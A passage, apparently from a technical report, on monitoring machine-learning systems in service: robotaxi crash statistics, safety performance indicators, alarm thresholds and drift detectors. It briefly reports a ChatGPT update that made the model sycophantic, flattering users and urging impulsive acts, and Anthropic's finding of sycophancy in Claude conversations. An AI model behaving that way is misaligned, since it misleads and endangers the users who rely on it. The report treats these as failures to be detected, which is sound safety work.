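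expected recall = (found + 1) ÷ (found + missed + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (found + missed + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting point, which has less effect as more data are collected. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 people and missed 17, so the expected recall is 6 ÷ 24 and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ 24.

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
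| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A person crossing in fog can learn almost nothing from the pooled figure, despite its apparent precision. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to test more or to restrict use in fog, but it may already show a real weakness. If the 22 observations were independent, the true recall in fog would probably be between 0.10 and 0.44, well below the figure for clear days. They may not be independent, because the 22 people could come from a handful of images, and one badly blurred image could account for many of the misses.

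CUBICS also combines the situations into a total, weighting each by how often it occurs. Here the weights came from the same images, so the total has the same mean as the pooled figure, 0.653. Its uncertainty is about 21 times as large (0.00174 against 0.00008), because it reflects both the small amount of data for rare situations and the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the total's uncertainty was between 15 and 25 times as large as the pooled figure's.

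Under the formula for uncertainty, a factor of 21 has the same effect as reducing the number of observations from 24,650 to about 1,150. This widens the margin of error only from about 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The separate estimates are more useful than the total, because even a wider margin around 0.653 doesn't come near 0.25.

The method depends on knowing which situation each observation belongs to. If the system gives rain a probability of 80 per cent, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a miss towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, but the estimate for foggy dawns was sensitive to small amounts of moved evidence. They conclude that wrong labels mostly blur the differences between situations and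 don't produce false precision.

By their formula, however, the estimate for fog would double to 0.51 if 1 per cent of the clear-day observations were mislabelled as fog, with the usual mix of hits and misses. At 5 per cent it would be 0.61, with an uncertainty of only 0.008, a tenth of the original. The system would then appear both adequate and well tested in fog. A system is also likely to misjudge the weather in fog, so somebody should check the labels of rare situations by hand.

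The starting point affects the estimates less than the labels do. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the fog estimate only from 0.22 to 0.28. In a simulated trial of eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates settled close to the true values within 5,000 cycles.

CUBICS has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. They have so far applied it only to single components. It counts missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone directly ahead. It gives old observations the same weight as new ones, even if the component's performance has changed. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, so ten conditions make 1,024, most of which would have hardly any data. The situations also leave out conditions that nobody has thought of.

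### The robotaxi record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest public record of driving without a human driver. It reports 220.6 million such miles in five American metropolitan areas up to March 2026, with 82 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June the total was 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

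These are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, released an outside check in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, began with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with the automation off, which left 736. Many of these were tiny scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Counting every "maybe" as a yes, they kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a driver.

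Those 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 0.32 times theirs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

The two analyses agree on the reduction in injury crashes, although they count differently:

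| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To March 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.91 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Which Waymo crashes count | Any with an alleged injury | Only those a reasonable person would report |
| Human baseline | Weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives, with an addition for unreported crashes | Police reports from the whole urban area, with no addition |

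Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent. Its human baseline for San Francisco is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, nearly six times the figure that Teoh and colleagues use for a larger area including Oakland. These choices could easily have led to different conclusions, so the overall agreement is reassuring, but the rates for individual cities are much less certain.

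The confidence intervals also show where there is too little data to tell whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. In Austin, its crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but with only two crashes, the true rate could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. There were three crashes with cyclists, and the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data, covering over four times the miles, show 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 56. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the later figures imply about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction is probably between 83 and 99 per cent.

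Empty cars account for part of the advantage. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag opened are also down by 82 per cent, whether or not the car had a passenger. Data from Teoh and colleagues support this answer. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would rise from 21 to about 29, and the rate would still be about a third of the human rate.

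### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, doubts that such comparisons show as much as the headlines suggest. One objection is that the software keeps changing, so the miles were driven by many different systems. Waymo replies that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers. It adds that most of its miles are recent because its mileage has grown so fast, and that it assesses each new version against its safety case before release.

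This answers Koopman better for injuries than for deaths. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. If one version ran for a whole quarter, it would have about 34 injury crashes at the current rate, and a doubling of that number would stand out. Fatal crashes are too rare for the same comparison. At the human rate in the IIHS data, there would be about one in 50 million miles, so a quarter without any would be weak evidence about that version's fatal crash rate.

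His second objection concerns events that never appear in crash statistics. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), he argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. An opinion piece in Streetsblog lists vehicles that block bicycle lanes or emergency crews, or pass school buses. Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another car hits a stopped Waymo, which covers the danger to the driver behind but not to a patient in a delayed ambulance. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police data omit such vehicles for human drivers too. This keeps the comparison fair, but neither figure includes a collision between two other cars after a needless stop. The objection is therefore valid here, and a safety case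 would need separate evidence for these events.

There is little dispute that robotaxis have driven too few miles to judge fatal crashes. In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) said it would take more than 100 million miles to prove that robotaxis save lives. The notes to Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* describe Waymo's claims as about a billion miles short. Waymo itself says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

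The rule of three shows why the estimates differ so much. Teoh and colleagues studied 50 million miles with no fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had an average of 1.1 over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. The rule gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 for the human drivers. Ruling out a rate above the human one would take 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

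A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, though, if only because other drivers run into it. Human drivers would have had about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could still claim a lower rate after one fatal crash, but a second would raise the upper limit to 6.3, too high to support the claim. Over a billion miles, a fleet half as dangerous as human drivers would have about 11 fatal crashes instead of 22, which would usually be enough to show the difference. The billion-mile estimate is therefore reasonable for a fleet that is better than human drivers but far from perfect.

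Simulation can fill some of this gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. If the simulation is credible, this is useful evidence about the crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

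The record also covers no motorway driving and almost no driving in snow. Koopman warns against applying it to other companies, as do Teoh and colleagues. Those companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. The researchers had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, and their results appeared a year and a half after the last crash they counted.

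## Choosing safety indicators and their alarm thresholds

The IIHS results came out a year and a half after the last crash they covered. A company that runs shuttles every day needs to know much sooner when a claim in its safety case stops being true, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Engineers use *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) for this, and must decide what to count and how high the count may go before someone has to act. A mistake in either choice can make the indicator useless.

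### How an indicator differs from other measurements

In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane set three conditions for an SPI. Its value must be measured rather than derived from theory, it must have a threshold, and comparing the value with the threshold must provide evidence for or against a particular claim in the safety case. They call any other metric a key performance indicator (KPI). How smoothly a shuttle takes corners is a KPI, since passengers care about it but it may have little to do with crashes. A camera's miss rate of 1 per cent is also not an SPI until someone has worked out what miss rate the rest of the shuttle can tolerate.

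An SPI also differs from a runtime monitor, which acts immediately in one vehicle, for example by stopping a shuttle when the detection function has missed a person. Many SPIs mean little for a single vehicle. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, the first incident may be the one allowed, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether there are too many.

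A breach of the threshold is evidence against the claim, but Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. In the robot cell, the log records a miss only when somebody steps on the mat, so the count leaves out any worker who climbs in past it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

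A *lagging* indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries. For rare harms, it almost never records anything. The town's limit for serious injuries caused by a shuttle failing to brake is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 500 years for the whole fleet. Even if the true rate were 100 times higher, the first injury would take about five years to occur on average. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone.

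A *leading* indicator measures events that tend to come before the harm. Suppose the engineers count close passes, in which a shuttle comes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h, and assume that one close pass in 10,000 results in a serious injury. A limit of one close pass per 10,000 hours then matches the limit of 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour. At that rate the fleet has 20 close passes a year, which is enough to learn from.

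The assumed ratio is the weak point, because the fleet would need 500 years to collect 10,000 close passes. UL 4600 recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging ones, and recalibrating. For the shuttles, this would mostly mean treating any pedestrian injury as a reason to doubt the ratio.

Indicators also differ in when they produce a new value. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. *Runtime* indicators produce values continuously during operation. Engineers update *event-driven* indicators after an event such as a major software release, and review *periodic* ones at long intervals. Close passes suit a runtime indicator. Engineers would check periodically whether the training images still represent the town's pedestrians, and the answer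 can be badly out of date by the next review.

### Deriving indicators from the safety argument

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) recommends deriving indicators from the assumptions behind the system's design. Each indicator should come with the assumption it checks, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. It is easier to use whatever the system already records, but Leveson reports that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

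Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, apply the same idea to a written safety argument. For each element of the argument, they ask what could happen in operation that would defeat it. They record the answer as a challenge, add the evidence that would support the challenge, and look for a way to detect that evidence.

One of their examples is a car's object detector. The safety case claims that the detector meets its safety requirement, and the challenge is that it does not do so on the road. Missed pedestrians would support the challenge, so the monitor counts misses per 1,000 miles across the fleet. The trigger is a rate 10 per cent above the rate in the tests. At that rate, the tests have failed to predict performance on the road, but the detector still meets the requirement because it comfortably exceeded it in the tests.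 The company therefore has some time to find out why the prediction failed.

Several of their other triggers need no statistics. For example, the claim that the test vehicle represents the real one fails if someone fits a different sensor or processor, so the trigger is a notice of that change. Other triggers are an unapproved software version and a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months. Engineers who look only at the vehicle's data stream could easily miss these triggers, because the information is in maintenance records.

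Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated the method but had not yet tested it on vehicles in service. Leveson reports the nearest thing to a test, at a drinking-water plant where a related method based on STPA produced 43 warning signs. The staff were already using six of them, and they and their managers considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. This suggests that a systematic search finds useful signs that experienced people miss, though nobody could say whether it prevented an accident.

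For the shuttles, the procedure could run as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Take a claim or an assumption. The record for the school crossing assumes that at most 1 per cent of the detection function's failures also disable the monitor.
2. Ask what observation would contradict it. Here, it would be several failures that disable both devices.
3. Find a sign that is measurable and common enough. The detection function should fail no more than once in five years across the fleet, so counting shared failures would take centuries. The engineers look for minor events with similar causes, such as both devices restarting within the same second.
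4. Choose the exposure, meaning the amount of operation over which to count. The assumption concerns a share of failures, so the engineers count shared restarts per 1,000 restarts of the detection function, not per hour.
5. Set the threshold. A share of 1 per cent would give ten shared restarts on average, so the alarm rings at 16, which chance alone would produce about 5 per cent of the time.
6. Name an owner and a response. When the alarm rings, the director of operations slows the shuttles at the crossing until someone has found the cause.

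Software can help with the last technical step. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes earlier work that derives monitors automatically from requirements, as long as each requirement already limits a specific quantity. People still have to do steps 2 and 3, which account for most of the difficulty.

A large safety case has more assumptions than anyone can monitor. Leveson advises monitoring those that could plausibly fail during the system's life, however unlikely that seems, because estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. Boeing assumed one failure of the 787's lithium-ion batteries in 10 million flight hours, but there were two in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two failures that early would have been about one in 74,000. Leveson's rule could produce a very long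 list, but she argues that good design makes many of the checks unnecessary. In one NASA study, most of the 250 potential risks didn't need continual checking.

### Indicators for three systems

The indicators below are inventions, to show what a complete entry looks like.

| | Driverless shuttle | Model that reads chest X-rays | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one close pass per 10,000 hours | Misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs | Replies unsafely in at most 2% of conversations about suicide |
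| Leading indicator | Close passes, measured by a separate laser scanner | Collapsed lungs that a radiologist finds and the model missed | Conversations in which two clinicians both judge a reply unsafe |
| Exposure | 20,000 hours | First 100 confirmed cases after a scanner update | 600 conversations, drawn at random each month |
| Alarm | 5 or more | 10 or more | 19 or more |
| New value | Runtime | Event-driven | Periodic |
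| Lagging indicator | Injured pedestrians | Patients treated too late | Reports of self-harm after a conversation |
| Owner | Director of operations | Head of radiology | Head of user safety |
| Response | Reduce speed | Stop using the model on that scanner | Return to the previous version |

Engineers can take some measures of driving from existing sources. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the UN's guidance on automated driving, lists sources such as SAE J3237, which defines metrics for assessing the driving itself.

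In the second column, the radiologist must read each X-ray before seeing the model's answer, or the two may make the same mistakes. The third column requires two clinicians because experts disagree about such replies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated a model's replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If only one clinician rated the replies, the alarm could easily depend on how strict that person is.

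### Setting the alarm threshold

The shuttles' claim allows one close pass per 10,000 hours, so the engineers should expect two in a window of 20,000 hours. An alarm at three would seem natural, but it would ring in 32 per cent of windows even if the claim were true. They choose five. If close passes happen independently and m is the number expected in a window, the chance of five or more is:

P(alarm) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

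At the allowed rate, m is 2 and the chance is 5 per cent. At three times the allowed rate, m is 6 and the chance is 71 per cent, so the alarm would still miss a tripled rate in more than a quarter of windows. Doubling the window to 40,000 hours, with the alarm at eight, keeps false alarms at the same level and detects more:

| True rate of close passes | Chance of an alarm: 5 in 20,000 hours | Chance of an alarm: 8 in 40,000 hours |
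|---|---|---|
| As allowed | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as high | 37% | 55% |
| Three times as high | 71% | 91% |

The longer window delays the alarm. The fleet takes 37 days to run 20,000 hours and 73 days to run 40,000. If the true rate is three times the allowed one, the fifth close pass comes after about 30 days on average and the eighth after about 49. The supplier also updates the software every three months, so the longer window covers most of the time a version is in use, and a window that spans an update mixes data from two versions.

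Two short windows in a row detect a tripled rate about as often as one long window (92 per cent against 91), and often sooner, but they give twice as many false alarms (10 per cent against 5). The better choice depends on how the town responds to an alarm. Slowing the shuttles for a few days causes little disruption, so the town can accept the short windows' extra false alarms, but it would want stronger evidence before withdrawing the fleet. It could use both the short and long windows, with a different response for each.

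With ten short windows a year, a single indicator gives about one false alarm every two years, so twenty such indicators would give about ten a year. People who have investigated ten false alarms may be slower to investigate the next one. This is a good reason to have fewer indicators, or to set higher thresholds for those tied to less severe hazards.

By the same arithmetic, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's trigger of 10 per cent above the test rate can produce frequent false alarms. If a fleet normally misses 20 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, it would miss more than 22 by chance alone in 28 per cent of 1,000-mile periods. To cut the false alarm rate to about 5 per cent, the operator would have to count over periods long enough to expect about 270 misses.

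With a count threshold like this one, a breach is only evidence against the claim, although Koopman and Kane treat a breach as showing that the claim is false. Working out how much the breach should lower confidence in the claim takes a separate calculation. The formula also assumes that close passes happen independently of one another. If roadworks push pedestrians off the pavement, five close passes in one morning may have a single cause, which is still worth finding.

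### How indicators fail

Under-reporting makes an alarm much less likely. If the shuttle service relied on staff to report close passes and staff reported only half, a rate three times the allowed level would appear to be one and a half times that level. The chance of an alarm would fall from 71 to 18 per cent. A campaign to encourage reporting would then make the service look more dangerous. Leveson doubts that reports of adverse events can be the main source of warnings, and recommends periodic audits as well. Automatic measurement, such as with the laser scanner in the table, avoids some of the problem.

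Developers can game a safety indicator without bad intentions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, partly using the same kind of ratings, and the results were good. User approval is much weaker evidence that a model is safe once the company has trained the model to win approval. The ratings probably weren't the only cause of the sycophancy, since OpenAI thinks several changes contributed.

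A rate can also improve because its denominator has changed. If the town adds night services on empty streets and runs 50 per cent more hours, close passes per hour fall by a third, though a pedestrian at noon is no safer. An example indicator used by Herd, Heinemann and colleagues has a similar weakness. It checks whether a detector misses at least half of the traffic cones in an image, and it counts an image without any cones as a success. If 100 of 1,000 images contain cones and the detector fails in 50 of them, the measured failure rate is 5 per cent, but the rate among images with cones is 50 per cent. Close passes would be better measured per encounter with a pedestrian than per hour.

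Indicators for language models are usually measured as a share of either users or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If other users begin to write twice as many messages, the share of messages falls by about half, even though just as many users show these signs.

Such rare events are also hard to detect. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is a true case and that a classifier, with error rates invented for this example, finds 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it flags 90 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the number of true cases doubled, the total flagged would rise by only 8 per cent. A slightly stricter or looser classifier could hide that rise, or produce a similar one when true cases had not increased.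 OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures, and that later figures may not be comparable. A company that changes its classifier should therefore run the old and new versions on the same messages for a while.

Averages hide the groups at greatest risk here too. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports finding sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. A single alarm threshold of, say, 10 per cent for the overall rate would have missed both problems.

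Someone under pressure can also silence an alarm by moving its threshold. Before the gas release at Bhopal in 1984, staff at the Union Carbide plant switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money. The tank would then always be warmer, so they raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed any early warning.

Civil aviation's method for setting alert levels has a milder version of this problem. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, guidance from the UN's aviation agency, sets each year's alert levels at the previous year's average plus one, two and three standard deviations. Suppose an airline averages two incidents a month with a standard deviation of one, which gives alert levels of 3, 4 and 5. After a bad year with an average of four and a standard deviation of two, the levels become 6, 8 and 10. A month with six incidents would have exceeded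 all three of the old levels, but it doesn't exceed any of the new ones. TCAA, Tanzania's civil aviation authority, pairs such levels with a target, for example a 5 per cent improvement in the average each year. The target encourages improvement, but missing it doesn't restore the old alert levels.

A threshold that comes from a claim is harder to loosen quietly, because whoever loosens it must also change the claim. It also helps if someone other than the project's managers has to approve the change. Where managers face conflicting pressures, Leveson suggests giving an independent organisation responsibility for monitoring and action. She also wants companies to plan their response before an alarm goes off, when they have less reason to deny that anything is wrong.

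The hardest harm to prevent is one for which nobody has an indicator. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements looked good, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. It has since said that it will block a release because of such judgements even when the metrics are good. This rule is sensible for other systems too, as long as somebody records the testers' doubts and has to answer them, because otherwise decision-makers will usually favour the metrics.

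### Indicators on the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues treat the use of SPIs as an argument that can be wrong. They list 11 challenges to that argument and propose eight *meta-SPIs*, which are indicators of whether the SPIs work.

Two of these reveal missing indicators. One detects an accident that occurred without a breach of any SPI lower in the safety case, and the other detects a breach high in the argument that occurred without warning from lower SPIs. If a shuttle injured a pedestrian after months of normal counts, the engineers would have to ask which other events they should have counted.

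Three more indicators concern the analysis of breaches. The first detects a second breach of the same SPI before the team has finished investigating the last one, which means the team is overloaded and the company should restrict operation at once. The second detects an investigation that finds no clear cause, and the third detects minor breaches that continue with no explanation in the data. The remaining three concern the response. They detect a repair that doesn't stop the breaches, a revised set of SPIs that still gives no warning of serious breaches, and a restriction on operation that doesn't work. In the last case, the company should tighten the restriction and, if necessary, ground the fleet.

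Most of these need only dates and records that a company should have anyway, so they add little work, but they need their own thresholds. Even after a fully successful repair, the close-pass alarm has a 42 per cent chance of going off at least once in the following year's ten windows. A meta-SPI with a threshold of one further alarm would therefore often classify a successful repair as a failure. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and had not yet validated it in practice.

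A broken indicator can also fail to raise an alarm, and most meta-SPIs would reveal this only after something worse had happened. The operator can check for this directly by staging an event. For example, a shuttle could drive past a dummy at a distance of 80 centimetres once a month on a closed street. If the count of close passes doesn't rise by one, the counting is faulty.

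## Detecting drift in inputs, performance and operating conditions

The town can learn from counts of close passes that its shuttles have become more dangerous, but only after several pedestrians have been in danger. Engineers would rather notice the cause, such as a season of fog that the detector was not trained on. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in how those inputs relate to correct outputs, or in how the system is used, that can make earlier evidence stop applying. Ordinary computer monitoring misses drift because, as Nirujan and colleagues point out, a model can get worse while processor load and memory use stay normal. Engineers therefore need separate drift detectors, each of which misses some kinds of change.

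### Four things that can change

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age, temperature and blood tests. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to distinguish two kinds of drift. If the hospital starts admitting more young adults, the inputs change, which is called *covariate shift*. If a new strain of bacteria makes children unusually ill, the same readings now mean a higher risk. This change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs is called *concept shift*.

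The operating conditions can also move outside the approved domain, for example when someone uses the model in a children's ward although it was tested only on adults. People can also change how they use the model; for example, nurses who have seen too many false alarms may stop responding to real ones.

| What changes | What the hospital can observe at once | What it learns only later |
|---|---|---|
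| Inputs | Ages, readings, missing values | Whether the model is less accurate for the new patients |
| Relation of inputs to correct outputs | Almost nothing | Confirmed diagnoses that contradict the model |
| Operating conditions | Ward, equipment, software version | Whether the model happens to work there anyway |
| Use | Response times, share of alerts dismissed | Whether patients get treatment later as a result |

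Most of the last column depends on *labels*, the correct answers for individual cases. In the robot cell, the floor mat supplies a label within a second. A sepsis diagnosis can take days, and a tumour that a model missed on an X-ray may go undiscovered for years. The model's output can also make labels misleading. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then counts as a false alarm.

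None of these changes is necessarily harmful. A shift toward young adults would probably do no harm, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift toward a population much older than the one in the training data could do a lot of harm. Changes also differ in speed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a sudden lighting failure in a robot's warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. A check of single inputs can catch the lighting failure, but the plant growth may show up only when engineers compare batches of data over weeks.

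### Domain limits, unusual inputs and uncertain outputs

The simplest detector compares measured conditions with the limits of the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It checks six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side.

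Engineers can verify such rules line by line, but the rules cover only measured conditions. This ODD also required clear daylight, which the monitor couldn't check because the data contained no weather information. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues had to remove about 36 per cent of the 12,212 training images because they lay outside the permitted approach.

They also built an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detector, which, like SMIRK's autoencoder, looks for inputs unlike the training data. It works in three steps:

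1. Measure the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in every training image.
2. For each property, find the range that contains all but the most extreme values, with the cut-off at, say, 1 per cent.
3. Reject a new image if any of the four properties falls outside its range.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal values.

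*Uncertainty estimates* use the model's output instead. The method that needs the least compute rejects an answer when the model's confidence score is low. Another method, which needs more compute, trains several networks and rejects an answer when their answers differ. Both can fail, because networks often give wrong answers high confidence scores, and several networks can make the same mistake.

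*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often such sets contain the correct one. Engineers keep some labelled cases that the model didn't train on and score how poorly the model's prediction fits each correct answer, for example by the size of the error. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score would not be among the worst 10 per cent. Over many cases, at least 90 per cent of the sets then contain the correct answer, and a large set indicates uncertainty. The guarantee requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so drift can invalidate it.

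Dario and colleagues' remaining monitor examines the network's last layer. During development it records the range of values seen in correct detections, and in operation it rejects detections with values outside that range. They call this an *out-of-model-scope* monitor because it is meant to find errors, not just unusual images.

### Why an unusual input may still get a correct output

They tested the three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. The shares below follow from their published figures.

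| Monitor | Images rejected | Network wrong on the rejected images | Network wrong on the accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Domain limits | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unusual inputs | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Network's last layer | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The monitor for unusual inputs rejected almost a fifth of the images, but the network was wrong on these hardly more often than on the rest. Only the monitor of the network's last layer clearly picked out errors.

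In the study by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together cut accepted errors from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of all images, including the rejected ones. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut them to 12 per cent. The monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1 per cent of all images, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they reject too much for safety-critical use. The study's standard for a correct answer was strict, however, so some of the errors were boxes drawn slightly off the runway.

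They then corrupted the images. With the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29 per cent of them, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejected 95 per cent. With a medium frosted blur, the network's errors nearly doubled to 39 per cent, while the detector rejected 19.4 per cent, about the same as for clean images. The detector did much better with heavy noise, rejecting every image when the network was wrong on 82 per cent. So an OOD detector can be valuable for the corruptions its measurements pick up, but its alarm rate is weak evidence of the error rate. Engineers who want to rely on one should test how well it detects wrong outputs.

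### Distribution distances and SafeML

SafeML is a group of methods that compare the distribution of operating data with that of the training data. In the workflow that *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes, the system collects inputs in a buffer, measures their distance from the training data, and trusts the model while the distance stays below a threshold that the user sets. A common choice is the *Wasserstein distance*, which for a single quantity such as brightness is:

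W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here F(x) is the share of training values up to x, and G(x) is the same share for the operating data. For two samples of equal size, W is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. If four training images have brightness 40, 50, 60 and 70, and four new ones have 50, 55, 70 and 85, the differences are 10, 5, 10 and 15, so W is 10.

Chance alone would produce some distance, so the software runs a *bootstrap*. It draws many random batches from the training data and measures how far each lies from the whole. The *p-value* is the share of these batches that lie at least as far away as the new data. If 3 of 1,000 batches do, the p-value is 0.003.

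Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied this to traffic signs in a simulated convoy of automated cars. They compared each image with the training images of the sign the network had identified, separately for red, green and blue, and flagged the image if any p-value was 0.01 or less. In their probability model of the whole car, a flag at 40 km/h raised the probability of a "critical ML failure" from 4 to 54 per cent, and the car fell back to a simpler cruise control.

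The method flagged the misread signs for which the paper reports distances, including a dark, low-contrast one. But the researchers chose most of the images because the network had misread them, so the experiment gives no overall false-alarm rate. In the main comparison, two of the eight flagged cases involved a sign the network had read correctly. The paper also mentions occasional misses.

A p-value also becomes misleading with a lot of data. If a fleet records 100,000 images a day, a tiny but real change in average brightness will give a p-value near zero even though it doesn't matter. It would be better to set the threshold on the distance itself, after measuring how accuracy falls as the distance grows. *Keep your Distance* cites earlier work in which accuracy tended to fall this way, but the relation could be quite different for untested kinds of shift.

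### A sequential test that bets against the claim

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A monitor that tests one quantity every day at the 1 per cent level will raise three or four a year. A *sequential test* controls false alarms over its whole run, however often someone checks the result.

In an invented example, a hospital claims that its model errs on at most 2 per cent of patients, and the test bets that the true rate is 4 per cent. The score starts at 1. After each labelled case, the software multiplies it by the probability of that result at 4 per cent, divided by its probability at 2 per cent:

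error: 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2

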